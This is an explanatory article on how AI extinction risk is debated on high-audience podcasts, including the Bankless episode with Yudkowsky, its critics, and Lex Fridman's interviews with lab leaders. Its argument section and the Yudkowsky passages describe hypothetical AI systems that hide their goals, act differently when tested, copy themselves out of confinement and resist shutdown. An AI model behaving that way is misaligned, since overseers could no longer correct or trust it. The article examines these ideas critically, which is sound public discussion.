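# AI Risk on High-Audience Interview Podcasts

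## Which podcasts carry the AI risk debate, and what is the debate?

Since early 2023, long podcast interviews have been one of the main ways the public hears about AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe for humanity as a whole. Researchers had argued about it for years in books, papers and online forums that few outsiders read. The interviews, lightly edited conversations of about one to five hours between a host and one or two guests, brought the argument to a far larger audience. An early landmark was a February 2023 episode of Bankless, a cryptocurrency show, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky told the hosts that he expected AI to kill everyone.

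Much larger shows soon took up the subject. Their guests include lab leaders, the chief executives and chief scientists of the companies that build the most capable AI models; safety researchers, who work inside or outside those companies to prevent harm from advanced AI; and sceptics, who think the extinction argument is wrong or the danger greatly overstated.

### The extinction argument

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The argument that AI poses such a risk has six steps.

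1. Companies train AI systems; engineers do not write out the behaviour line by line. A training program adjusts billions of internal numbers, a little at a time, until the outputs score well. Researchers can so far interpret only fragments of what those numbers encode.
2. Training rewards behaviour, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. A system that aims to help and a system that aims at high marks act alike for as long as helping earns the marks.
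3. Tests do not settle which goal a system has. A system able to recognise a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards.
4. AI may pass human ability across the board. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, and some companies openly aim to build one.
5. A capable system with the wrong goals resists correction. Almost any goal is harder to reach once someone has switched the system off or retrained it. A system that plans well therefore has reason to hide its aims, copy itself and gather money and computing power, whatever it is ultimately after.
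6. Humans lose the contest that follows. The system need not hate anyone, since people could die as a side effect of its using the land, energy and materials they live on.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A reliable solution would remove the wrong goals that the later steps depend on, but a system that obeyed a bad owner would still be dangerous.

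Hosts often ask guests for their p(doom), the probability they give that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Answers run from well under 1% to above 95%, and part of that spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of each step in the argument. Hardly anyone disputes one of the six steps, that companies train these systems. If a guest gives each of the other five a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the result is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. At 60% a step, it is about 8%, so two guests can both find every step more likely than not and still end up far apart. However, a long enough chain makes almost anything look improbable, and a disaster might come by a route that skips a step. Guests also seldom say what period their number covers, or whether it assumes that governments step in.

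### The main replies

The oldest reply is that the danger is far off. This depends on timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. These sceptics think current systems lack something essential, such as the ability to keep learning from experience, and that more training of the same kind won't supply it. That position was easier to defend in early 2023, when chatbots made mistakes in school arithmetic, than it is in late 2026. Even if the sceptics are right about the timing, they have only partly answered the argument, because alignment might take just as long to solve.

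Lab leaders more often acknowledge the danger and say that their companies can manage it step by step. They release a system, watch what goes wrong, fix it and build the next one, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. Whether this can work depends heavily on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts many years, mistakes show up while they are still small, but if it lasts weeks, the first serious failure may come from a system that nobody can correct any more. Even in a slow takeoff, a system that conceals its aims gives developers no visible failure to learn from.

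Others answer that stopping would do more harm than continuing. A halt would delay new medicines and economic growth, and if only one company or country stopped, a less careful rival might take the lead. In American interviews, that rival is usually China. People can make this argument without disputing any of the six steps. A guest can put p(doom) at 20% and still oppose a pause because they think someone will build the technology anyway. Safety advocates respond that the world could recover from a delay but not from extinction, and that rivalry is a reason to negotiate a joint halt. The two sides then disagree about whether countries could verify that the others were complying.

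### How many people listen

Edison Research surveyed 2,050 Americans aged 12 and over in January 2026. Its *U.S. Podcast and Online Audio Consumption Reach Record Highs* (2026) reports that 58% had listened to or watched a podcast in the past month, equivalent to 167 million people, and 45% had done so in the past week, both record shares. A Pew Research Center newsletter citing Edison put podcasts at 40% of the time Americans spent on spoken-word audio in 2025, just ahead of talk radio at 39%.

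*Podcasts and News Fact Sheet* (Coleman, 2025) reports that 54% of adults in Pew's August 2025 survey had listened to a podcast in the past twelve months. That is lower than Edison's monthly figure despite covering a full year, probably because Pew asked about listening while Edison also counted watching. Pew found that 32% of adults get news from podcasts at least sometimes, up from 22% in 2020. The share is 39% among adults under 50, and it differs little between Republicans and Democrats.

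Many people now watch podcasts as well as listen to them. In the third quarter of 2026, more weekly podcast consumers in the United States named YouTube as their main service than any other, with Spotify at 17% and Apple at 9%, according to TALKERS's *Edison* (2026). YouTube's *Drop the mic* reported that more than 1 billion people worldwide used the site for podcasts each month as of January 2025. YouTube later told advertisers that these users watch over 100 million hours a day. That averages roughly three hours per person per month, or about one episode of Joe Rogan's show. These totals cover every genre, and AI is a small part of them.

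### What a view, a download and a rank each count

YouTube used to count a view only after a click or a few seconds of watching. According to YouTube (2026), it has counted views from the first frame since 24 August 2026, even when a video autoplays because a cursor is resting on its thumbnail. The stricter measure is now called an "engaged view". YouTube had already dropped the minimum watch time for Shorts, its videos of up to three minutes, on 31 March 2025. View counts from 2024 therefore follow a stricter rule than those from autumn 2026, and the total for an old interview that is still collecting views combines both.

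The Diary of a CEO, the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett's show, illustrates the problem. PodSubs' *The Diary Of A CEO passes Joe Rogan* (2026) reports that the show's owner, FlightStory, counted 1.03 billion channel views between 1 January and 30 October 2026, 2.6 times the 399 million in the first ten months of 2025. But the 2026 total includes Shorts as well as the 87 full-length episodes from those months, and its last nine weeks fall under the looser definition. The show clearly grew, but these two numbers don't show how much its full-length viewing increased.

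A download means that a server delivered a file. The rules for counting downloads come from IAB Tech Lab, a standards body for digital advertising, and PPC Land (2026) described the July 2026 draft. The server must have sent enough of the episode to play for one minute, and repeat requests from the same app at the same internet address within a set window count once. A download counts even if nobody pressed play, and many apps fetch new episodes automatically. IAB Tech Lab chose the term "downloads" over "listens" because the firms that count them usually cannot see whether anyone listened. The count also depends on which of the permitted windows a firm uses. In the draft's worked example, one device requests an episode four times between Monday night and Wednesday night, which counts as either two or three downloads depending on the window.

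Download counts also exclude what people watch on YouTube. Webster's *Media Roundtable Discusses Measurement* reports an estimate by Pete Birsinger, who runs the measurement company Podscribe, that only about half of podcast consumption now happens through downloads. Spotify has its own unit, the play, which since June 2026 has required at least thirty seconds of listening or watching, according to its *Introducing a New Standard for Podcast Plays and Upgraded Creator Analytics Experience*.

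Adding these figures together doesn't give the number of people who heard or watched an episode. Someone who watches ten minutes of an interview on YouTube and finishes it on a podcast app is counted twice, as one view and one download. Someone whose phone downloads the episode automatically is counted even if they never open it.

Podcast charts rank shows without giving audience figures, and each chart uses a different measure. Joe Rogan's show ranked first on Spotify in 2026, both worldwide and in the United States (Stern, *Spotify Wrapped 2026 Results Revealed*, 2026). It ranked third on Apple's American chart, according to an article Stern published two days earlier (*Joe Rogan Dethroned as Apple Podcasts Reveals Most Popular Podcasts of 2026*, 2026). It was second on YouTube's annual ranking, which counts only American watch time (Inquisitr, *Raj Shamani's Figuring Out passes Joe Rogan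 as YouTube's most-subscribed podcast*, 2026).

The ranking of The Diary of a CEO varies more. On Spotify, it was second worldwide and sixth in the United States. Edison, which ranks shows by weekly reach using interviews with podcast consumers, placed it second in Britain and sixteenth in the United States for the third quarter of 2026. Podnews reports the British ranking in *The Top 25 Podcasts in the UK for Q3 2026* (2026) and the American one in *The Top 50 Podcasts in the US for Q4 2025* (2026), a page whose title names the wrong quarter.

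The Ezra Klein Show also ranked sixteenth in the United States in September 2026, according to TALKERS's *Crime Junkie Stays Atop Podtrac’s September 2026 Top Podcasts Chart* (2026). The matching rank doesn't mean its audience equals Bartlett's, because the measurement firm Podtrac compiled that chart from monthly audiences and included only participating networks. Podtrac's and Edison's rankings can differ widely. For late 2025, Podtrac put the political show MeidasTouch first and Edison put it eighteenth. Podnews' *A new top 50 US podcasts ranker for Q4/2025* links this gap to Podtrac's inclusion of video clips and its global scope.

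### The shows

Eight English-language shows have carried much of the debate. Five of them fall outside the Edison ranking's American top 20, so the ranking gives only an upper limit on their audience size.

| Show | Host's background | Usual length | Typical guest | Latest audience figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bankless | Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, cryptocurrency entrepreneurs | 1 to 2 hours | Cryptocurrency founders and investors | Outside the US top 20 by weekly reach, Q3 2026 (Edison, in Podnews) |
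| Lex Fridman Podcast | Computer scientist with a research post at MIT | 2 to 5 hours | Scientists, technology executives, politicians | Outside the US top 20 by weekly reach, Q3 2026 (Edison, in Podnews) |
| The Joe Rogan Experience | Comedian and martial-arts commentator | 2.5 to 3 hours | Comedians, fighters, authors, public figures | 1st in the US by weekly reach, Q3 2026 (Edison, in Podnews) |
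| Dwarkesh Podcast | Dwarkesh Patel, who began the show as a computer science student | 1 to 3 hours | AI researchers, lab leaders, historians | Outside the US top 20 by weekly reach, Q3 2026 (Edison, in Podnews) |
| The Diary of a CEO | Steven Bartlett, entrepreneur and investor | 1.5 to 2.5 hours | Business founders, health and psychology authors | 22.3 million YouTube subscribers, late November 2026 (Daily Beast, in Inquisitr) |
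| The Ezra Klein Show | New York Times opinion columnist, co-founder of Vox | 1 to 1.5 hours | Policy experts, politicians, authors | 16th in the US by monthly audience among participating networks, September 2026 (Podtrac, in TALKERS) |
| Hard Fork | Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, technology journalists | About 1 hour, often shared with news discussion | Technology executives, researchers, reporters | Outside the US top 20 by weekly reach, Q3 2026 (Edison, in Podnews) |
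| Interesting Times | Ross Douthat, conservative New York Times opinion columnist | About 1 hour | Political and religious thinkers, technology figures | Outside the US top 20 by weekly reach, Q3 2026 (Edison, in Podnews) |

Bartlett's subscriber figure is an imperfect measure of his current audience because it still counts people who signed up years ago and have since lost interest. The totals also change quickly. FlightStory announced 21.3 million subscribers on 2 November 2026, just enough to pass Rogan, according to Podnews' *The Diary Of A CEO becomes the most-subscribed podcast* (2026). Eleven days later, the Indian entrepreneur Raj Shamani's show had passed them both, according to Podnews' *Figuring Out with Raj Shamani becomes first podcast in the world* (2026).

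## What did the February 2023 Bankless episode say, and what followed?

Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman normally interview cryptocurrency founders and investors. In early 2023 they wanted an episode on AI because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier and which Adams said about 100 million people had already tried. Yudkowsky had ties to their audience because cryptocurrency holders, including Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, had given money to his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment. He was also on sabbatical, so he had time for podcasts. The hosts planned to end by discussing how AI and cryptocurrency would fit together, but they didn't get to it.

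Bankless' *We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) came out on 20 February and runs for 98 minutes in its audio version.

### The argument in the order listeners heard it

In the *Full Transcript* of the episode, Adams first asks whether ChatGPT is dangerous. Yudkowsky says ChatGPT itself poses no danger because it isn't smart enough. He worries more about the money going into AI, because even if investors wasted 99% of $10 billion, the rest could still pay for a real advance. He hopes the technology will stall for ten years, but he doesn't expect it to.

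He then explained superintelligence in terms that suited an audience of investors. An ordinary person can't beat the market's estimate of next week's Microsoft share price, because the price already reflects whatever that person knows. A chess engine has a similar advantage in choosing actions, because no human can find a better move than the one it makes. A superintelligence would have that advantage over all of humanity, on every question and choice. People couldn't predict its moves, but they could predict that it would win, just as an amateur playing the chess engine Stockfish can expect to lose without knowing how.

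Adams asked what it would be like to experience such a thing. Yudkowsky answered that people mostly wouldn't experience it, because they would be dead. In his scenario, a lab builds a system that can write its own successor, and the improvements build on each other while the system keeps quiet. It emails orders to companies that make DNA and proteins, pays someone to mix what arrives in the post, and gets microscopic machines that copy themselves using air and sunlight. A couple of days later, "everybody on earth falls over dead in the same second". He added that this was only the plan he could think of, and that something smarter might find a better one.

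The hosts asked why an AI would hate people. Yudkowsky said it wouldn't need to, since people are made of atoms it could use for something else. He pictured all possible minds as a giant sphere, with humanity occupying a tiny part of it. He said the sphere contains kind minds too, but nobody knows how to build one on purpose. He thought current methods couldn't even get an AI to do a task with no moral content, such as copying a strawberry cell for cell, without destroying the world as a side effect.

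Yudkowsky drew his evidence from evolution. Over millions of generations, natural selection shaped humans for a single result, the spread of their genes, yet they had no idea what genes were. Instead, they had drives for things like sex and rich food, which spread their genes in the environment where they evolved. Today the same drives lead people to have sex with condoms and eat ice cream. Selecting hard for one outcome therefore doesn't guarantee a mind that wants it, and Yudkowsky expected AI training to go wrong in a similar or worse way.

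The remaining hour was mostly about why Yudkowsky thought nobody would fix this in time. New scientific fields start out optimistic and learn from their failures. In 1955, the founders of AI thought ten researchers could make substantial progress in two months on problems that took about seventy years. Yudkowsky believed people could solve alignment too if they had fifty years and unlimited retries, but he expected the first serious failure to kill everyone.

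Adams asked why good AIs couldn't fight the bad ones, and Yudkowsky answered that nobody knows how to make a good one. Adams then asked why countries couldn't agree to be careful, as they had with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky told him to imagine that anyone could build a nuclear weapon out of laundry detergent, that these weapons produced gold as they got bigger, and that beyond some size, which nobody could calculate, they would ignite the atmosphere. He also predicted that superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AI systems had killed a million people, which would leave governments without a smaller catastrophe to react to. When pressed on how long was left, he said it could be three years, which have since passed, or fifteen, and that he doubted it would be fifty.

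### What the hosts missed

Adams and Hoffman recorded their introduction after the interview. Adams told people not to listen if they weren't ready for an existential crisis. He said he wanted to refute his guest but added, "I don't even know enough to fully disagree with anything he's saying".

He also criticised himself, rightly, for asking several questions at once. At one point he asked why an AI couldn't be like a gentle parent, what its goals would be, and why it couldn't ignore people the way people mostly ignore ants. Yudkowsky replied with the sphere of minds, and the interview didn't return to the ants. After the scenario with the microscopic machines, Adams said he had a million questions and let Hoffman go first, and Hoffman went back to definitions. Neither host asked whether chemists think such machines are possible, or how an AI could get them to work without a long series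 of failed experiments. When Yudkowsky finished the evolution argument, Hoffman checked that he had understood it and asked what the parallel with AI was. The hosts then moved on to why astronomers haven't seen any aliens.

The hosts asked Yudkowsky whether this was the consensus view, and he said it wasn't. They also asked whom they should talk to next. He named Paul Christiano as his main technical critic and said the economist Robin Hanson also disagreed with him. Bankless later interviewed both.

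Near the end, Adams said it felt pointless to move on to cryptocurrency. He compared himself and Hoffman to patients just diagnosed with a terminal illness. When he read the show's compulsory warning that crypto is risky, Hoffman added that it was apparently less risky than AI. Bankless told listeners in the show notes that the conversation had sent the hosts into an existential crisis and that there was no going back once they started. On 21 February the hosts released Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023), half an hour of their reactions. Debriefs were normally for paying members, but the hosts shared this one with everyone because "the fate of humanity might depend on it".

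The hosts, two cheerful businessmen, had sat down to talk about technology and came away frightened. Their distress gave even listeners who couldn't follow the argument a reason to take it seriously. The hosts' reaction is good evidence that Yudkowsky could persuade newcomers, but poor evidence that he was right, because a bad argument would have frightened them just as much if they couldn't find its weak points.

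### Listeners' questions and the collectibles

Yudkowsky had offered to come back, and shortly after the release he answered questions in a live audio session on Twitter. Some of the questions were sharper than the hosts' own. One listener pointed out that an AI has no hands, so it would depend on people to do anything physical. Hoffman pressed the point, suggesting that the scenario needed robots that didn't exist yet. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence would invent what it needed, as humans had invented their own technology.

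Adams returned to animals, noting that people leave most of them alone. Yudkowsky answered that people keep cows because they can't turn grass into meat themselves, whereas a superintelligence could design something better than a cow or a human. He agreed that a superintelligence would spare humanity if it cared about people even slightly, but he thought making it care slightly was as hard as making it care completely.

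Another question, from the show's online community, was whether AI would absorb human values by learning from human writing. Yudkowsky saw faint hope there. He said a system that predicts people well probably does understand something about their values, but nobody knew how to make that understanding control what the system does.

Bankless (2023) also offered 100 digital collectibles of the episode, with artwork based on Yudkowsky's remark that nobody knows how to create a good AI, and promised MIRI 10% of the proceeds. A full transcript appeared online with a note that the podcast had "gotten a lot of traction".

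### Quintin Pope's objections

The most detailed reply came that spring from Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%. He had noticed that optimists tended to dismiss Yudkowsky's conclusion without engaging with his arguments, so he answered the episode claim by claim.

Pope mainly criticized the evolution analogy. He argued that evolution acts on genes, which only set up a brain that then learns skills and values from its surroundings. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't reward them for caring about it. AI developers have more control, he said, because training directly changes the numbers that store what a network has learned. A network trained on human writing will also have some concept of human values.

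Pope also thought that comparing ancient humans with modern ones was misleading, because they are different learners who grew up in different worlds, whereas the worry about AI is that a single trained system will change its behaviour in new situations. He explained the ice cream example more simply, saying that people learn to seek out ice cream because eating it triggers a reward in the brain. He concluded that developers should not reward an AI for bad behaviour, but admitted that this is difficult, partly because they often use reward systems they don't fully understand.

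This badly weakens the analogy, which was Yudkowsky's main example of a training process producing the wrong goals. It doesn't remove the underlying problem, because developers can withhold rewards only from bad behaviour they notice.

Pope next objected to Yudkowsky's argument about generality. Yudkowsky had called humans only partly general, because evolution made them better at running and throwing than at programming, and he feared a mind that could reprogram itself for any task. Pope answered that simple learning methods are already very general. Researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, to process language, but it also handles images, audio and games with hardly any changes. He expected such methods to keep improving with more data and larger models, without a radically new approach, and so far he has been right. He also expected existing alignment techniques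 to keep working as AI improved, because they had usually survived earlier advances. This second prediction is harder to test, because it matters most for systems too capable for people to check.

He also rejected the picture of the sphere. He argued that the minds engineers could build in the near future occupy a small part of it, because only a few learning methods work well and nearly all of the training data comes from people. AI systems should therefore resemble each other, and humans, more than the sphere suggests. Pope's point makes a completely alien mind less likely, but it doesn't make a trustworthy one likely, since humans are all in the same tiny corner of the sphere and some of them are murderers.

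Several shorter objections followed:

- **The strawberry.** No parent could raise a child to care only about copying a strawberry, so Pope thought it was a strange test of alignment. He would train an AI on broad aims, such as following instructions and not disrupting things, and then give it the task.
- **Computer security.** Yudkowsky wanted alignment researchers to think like security experts, who assume that an attacker will find any flaw. Pope replied that nobody is attacking the training process. A defence that stops 99% of attacks soon fails because attackers adapt, while a training method that produces good values 99% of the time is close to a solution. He accepted that a misaligned AI, once it existed, would be an attacker.
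- **The game of Go.** Yudkowsky had cited the speed at which AI went from matching professional Go players to beating the world champion. Pope noted that Go has a clear score and that computers can play endless practice games. Abilities across many tasks tend to rise more smoothly.
- **Being wrong.** Yudkowsky had said that he must be mistaken about something, but that mistakes rarely make a rocket easier to build. Pope pointed out that Yudkowsky wasn't the one building the rocket. He was the critic predicting that it would fail, and finding errors in a critic's case should make people more hopeful.

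Yudkowsky first replied that the essay was rather long and asked Pope for its strongest point. He also wondered why anyone would respond to an unscripted podcast for beginners when he had published more careful versions of the same arguments. Pope offered his section on self-improvement, but said he most wanted an answer on evolution. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had misunderstood his point about self-improvement, which was only that a model like GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time someone uses it. Pope added the correction to his essay and argued that this limitation was a design choice, because researchers had already built systems that learn while running and these weren't dramatically better.

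Other readers argued about whether this was good enough. Some were angry that a writer known for very long essays had complained about length, especially since people who share his views often say that critics won't engage with the details. His defenders answered that he had already debated Christiano and others at great length, and that asking for one point was better than ignoring the essay.

The complaint about engaging with a podcast was weak. Pope had read the written versions, and seven months earlier he had published a reply to the evolution argument in one of them. Pope said that post had drawn less than 5% as many comments in seven months as his podcast essay drew in a day, so responding to the podcast was the better way for Yudkowsky's critics to start a discussion. Yudkowsky had no duty to answer every critic, but his short replies did not answer Pope's objection to the evolution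 argument.

### Hanson and Christiano on the same show

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had been arguing with Yudkowsky about AI for more than a decade. Bankless released its interview with Hanson to paying members on 15 April as *We're Not Going to Die* (2023), and to the public two days later as *Eliezer is Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023).

Pope had disputed how training works, but Hanson objected mainly that the world rarely changes in the way Yudkowsky described. He told Bankless that the scenario combines many unlikely assumptions. In it, someone sets an AI the task of improving itself. The AI finds one huge improvement, although most progress comes in small steps. The improvement helps with nearly every kind of task, and it keeps producing gains over many orders of magnitude. The owners don't notice until the system can resist them. The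 system also stops being a tool and starts making its own plans, and its goals change completely. Hanson didn't put a number on each assumption, but if each of the seven had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the probability of the whole scenario would be just under 1%.

Some of these assumptions look less far-fetched now. Hanson said that AI systems seldom worked on improving themselves and mostly weren't agents, which was a better description of 2023 than of late 2026. Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't need all seven assumptions. The owners might notice the danger and carry on for fear of losing to a competitor, which is how he described Google and Microsoft in the live session. He also claimed that nobody knows how to give an AI good goals in the first place, not that it would start with good goals and lose them. Hanson hadn't heard the episode when Bankless interviewed him, which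 may explain the mismatch.

Hanson expected our descendants, including artificial ones, to end up with very different values from ours, just as we have abandoned much of what our ancestors held sacred. Hoffman objected that children at least start out like their parents, while an AI would be a completely new form of life. Hanson replied that AIs would also start out like us, because companies build them to do human jobs and language models learn from human writing. He imagined many AI systems competing and trading, mostly within the law, and worried more about regulation than about AI itself. *We're Not Going to Die* still raised the possibility of people becoming the AIs' pets.

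Hanson also thought the change could come quickly once it began. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from someone who sides with Yudkowsky, quotes Hanson's forecast that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy will start doubling every few months, compared with every fifteen years now.

The hosts were better prepared this time because they could put Yudkowsky's arguments to his opponent. Adams asked whether humans were already an example of an intelligence that had taken over and stopped pursuing what evolution selected it for.

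The next guest was Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and had previously led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. In *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano*, Adams and Hoffman (2023) asked how big, hard and solvable the problem was. They discussed possible solutions with him, such as training AI to be honest, looking inside neural networks, and scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Members could listen from 22 April and everyone else from 24 April.

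In *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, Hoffman reports that Christiano put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 10 to 20%. Christiano also disagreed with Yudkowsky about how it might happen. He thought the most likely route was that people would first use AI everywhere, until it was obvious that the systems would succeed if they turned on humanity. That route would at least give people time to see the danger growing.

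Bankless promoted the interview in contradictory ways. In its description of the interview's 24 collectibles, Bankless (2023) announced a mission "to calm our fears on AI", while Hoffman told his newsletter readers that this was not a drill and asked them to spread the word. In two months he had gone from knowing little about alignment to campaigning on it. The show kept returning to the subject, including in a July episode with Nate Soares of MIRI, Bankless' *Revolutionizing AI* (2023).

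### How much of the alarm came from the episode?

The episode had 294,537 YouTube views in September 2025, before YouTube loosened its definition of a view, according to a saved copy of its page (Bankless, 2023). That count excludes people who listened in podcast apps. Still, it amounts to about one view for every 340 people who had tried ChatGPT by the time of the recording.

ChatGPT must have caused far more of the alarm that spring than the episode did, and it was the reason Bankless wanted an episode on AI. On 3 March, Hanson (2023) wrote in *AI risk, again* that language models had "recently spooked a great many", and he described a Twitter feed full of people calling for regulation. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and about a week later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful. At the end of May, leading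 researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They had far more influence than Bankless, many of them had known the arguments for years, and nothing suggests that they acted because of a podcast.

The episode did have some smaller effects. It prompted Pope's essay, turned two cryptocurrency hosts into campaigners, and reached commentators who had paid little attention to Yudkowsky's critics. One was Richard Hanania, a political writer, who describes being "taken aback" by the episode in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. He tried to book both Yudkowsky and Hanson for his own podcast but got only Hanson, who put the chance of a fast takeoff ending the world at less than 1%. During their conversation, Hanania mentioned a Yudkowsky interview that had attracted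 a lot of attention online, but he couldn't remember the name of the show.

Yudkowsky had expected the interview to do more harm than good. He told the hosts that anyone hoping for a political solution hadn't understood the technical problem, and he brought up shutting down the world's large computing clusters only when Hoffman hypothetically offered him godlike powers. Five weeks later, in an essay for *Time*, he asked governments to shut those clusters down. He also made his case on Lex Fridman's and Dwarkesh Patel's shows that spring and, much later, on podcasts from the *New York Times*.

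## How does Lex Fridman interview lab leaders, safety researchers and sceptics?

Five weeks after the Bankless episode, Yudkowsky made his argument to Lex Fridman, a host who knew the field. Fridman has been a research scientist at MIT since 2015, working on robotics, machine learning and human-AI interaction, according to The Deep Dive's *Breaking Down The Hate On Lex Fridman*. He had brought up existential risk well before ChatGPT. Introducing the physicist Max Tegmark in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark*, a January 2021 interview, he said that AI researchers gave the subject little thought because they saw their algorithms as useful but dumb.

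When guests explain how AI works, Fridman draws on his technical training to raise objections, and he often objects again after hearing the answer. When they talk about AI's dangers, he is more likely to ask for their view, sum it up and move on. He does this with guests on every side of the argument.

### His usual questions

Fridman likes to ask guests to "steelman" a view they reject, or give the strongest case for it. In March 2023 he asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to steelman Yudkowsky's belief that AI will probably kill everyone. Altman recommended one of Yudkowsky's essays, which he called well reasoned, but he didn't go through its argument, so listeners who hadn't read the essay didn't learn what the case was.

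Yudkowsky told Fridman a few days later that he didn't believe in steelmanning. He wanted people to describe his position the way he would, without trying to improve it. He had a point, because people asked to present a rival's view tend to pick a version they can already answer.

Fridman also likes to end with big personal questions. The last topics in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* are ego, advice for young people, mortality and love. The answers aren't always comforting. When Fridman asked for advice for young people, Yudkowsky told them not to expect a long life. A year later, Fridman asked the AI researcher Yann LeCun about hope, and LeCun compared AI to the printing press.

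### Lab leaders

In his answer about Yudkowsky, Altman admitted there was some chance that AI would kill everyone, and said people had to acknowledge it or they wouldn't put enough effort into preventing it. He thought the field needed new techniques, and the only way he knew to find them was to learn from early mistakes and avoid situations where the first attempt had to succeed. He also complained that much safety research dated from before people believed in today's methods and hadn't been updated to reflect them. He said the safest course was to reach AGI (AI about as capable as people at most mental work) soon and then have a slow takeoff.

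After Altman said that his company's future products might kill everyone, Fridman followed up on takeoff and on pressure from competitors, but he didn't ask the obvious next question, which was how likely disaster would have to be before OpenAI stopped.

Altman returned in March 2024, not long after OpenAI's board had fired him and taken him back within days. He now said that losing control of AI wasn't his top worry, though he had worried about it more in the past and might again. He called a system escaping onto the internet a "theatrical" risk, meaning a vivid danger that can take over the discussion. When Fridman asked why it worried him less, Altman replied that the problem was very hard and that good people were working on it, which didn't explain what had changed.

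Fridman's best question that day was whether Altman trusted himself with the power of building AGI first. Altman said that no single person should control OpenAI or AGI. He then made a serious admission for a chief executive, conceding to a friendly interviewer that the board had the legal right to fire him but that it hadn't worked in practice. He called this a failure of governance.

Fridman's November 2024 episode on Anthropic runs for about five hours and has three guests: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Amanda Askell, who works on the character of the company's model, Claude; and Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* opens with Amodei extrapolating from recent progress. He said AI had been at about high-school level two years before and at undergraduate level the previous year, and was starting to reach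 PhD level. He told Fridman that if that trend continued, very powerful AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, though he listed several things that might delay it.

Amodei described two main dangers. The first was misuse. Few people are both willing and able to kill on a huge scale, but AI could give that ability to others who are willing. The second was that AI systems would act against their makers' intentions as people gave them more independence. Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards as models reached set levels of ability. Amodei said he wouldn't be surprised if a model reached the third level, which partly concerns help with biological and chemical weapons, in 2025. Anthropic applied that level's safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

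Some of Fridman's most pointed questions came from users who found Claude preachy or thought it had got worse. On safety, he mostly let Amodei explain the policy. He could have asked a harder question about what Anthropic would do if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready and a competitor kept going. The long format gave Olah time, which he probably wouldn't have had in a half-hour interview, to explain how researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to particular ideas, including deception.

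Fridman interviewed Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, in July 2025 and asked for his p(doom), as he had asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, the month before. Hassabis wouldn't give a number because he thought it would imply a precision nobody has, but he said the risk was definitely not zero and probably not negligible. Like Amodei, he worried about both bad actors and AI systems that act on their own. He put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%. Fridman could have asked what would persuade him to delay a technology that he thought could lead to disaster and that his company might finish within five years.

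The 2026 interviews have covered extinction much less. Summify's *Lex Fridman* lists sixteen numbered episodes between 13 January and 10 November, and no title names the head of a leading AI lab or mentions existential risk. The guest closest to a lab leader was Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that AI developers depend on. On Audible, the show's description of his March interview calls Nvidia "the engine powering the AI computing revolution". In October Fridman released a video of a visit to Taiwan with Huang.

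Fridman spent longer on AI in January, when he interviewed the researchers Nathan Lambert and Sebastian Raschka for the episode *State of AI in 2026*. According to Raschka's *State of AI 2026 with Sebastian Raschka, Nathan Lambert, and Lex Fridman*, they spoke for four and a half hours and left AGI timelines and the long-term effects on society for the end. In February Peter Steinberger discussed security in an interview about OpenClaw, the AI agent he created, according to Metacast's *Lex Fridman Podcast*. Only one 2026 episode title mentions an AI crisis, and that episode, on 26 October, is about the crisis in mathematics.

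### Yudkowsky and the slow aliens

The Yudkowsky interview came out on 30 March 2023 and lasts almost three and a half hours. Its longest chapter, at 52 minutes, is about how AI might kill everyone. On Bankless, Yudkowsky had answered that question by describing a scenario with mail-order DNA and microscopic machines. With Fridman, he tried a thought experiment, hoping Fridman would work out the answer himself.

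Fridman was asked to imagine that aliens had trapped him in a box connected to their version of the internet. In this scenario, he thinks so much faster than the aliens that they seem almost frozen, and he wants their world to be different. He was then asked how he would get out and what he would do next.

Fridman first thought of getting an alien to help him. Yudkowsky pointed out that every conversation would take ages from inside the box, and that it would be quicker for Fridman to find a flaw in the aliens' software and copy himself out through it. Yudkowsky then supposed that the aliens ran something like factory farms, which Fridman would want to shut down and they would want to keep. By the time they noticed, it would be too late to stop him, and they would lose even if he bore them no ill will. Yudkowsky wanted the example to convey what it means to be in conflict with something smarter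 than you.

The exercise went badly. Fridman was reluctant to imagine himself as someone who would take over a world, and he kept changing the subject. In an online discussion of the episode, *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, one listener complained that whenever Yudkowsky built towards an important insight, Fridman changed the topic and Yudkowsky had to start again. Another found the exchange "pretty painful" and thought Yudkowsky should have given Fridman several answers to choose from. A third was more sympathetic to Fridman, suggesting that people who don't understand a point may also not see why they should try to understand it.

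Yudkowsky deserves some of the blame, because he had a particular answer in mind and Fridman had to guess it while millions of people might be listening. Fridman's reluctance also touched on a weakness in the analogy. It starts with a prisoner who wants something his captors oppose, and much of the disagreement is about whether AI would be like that.

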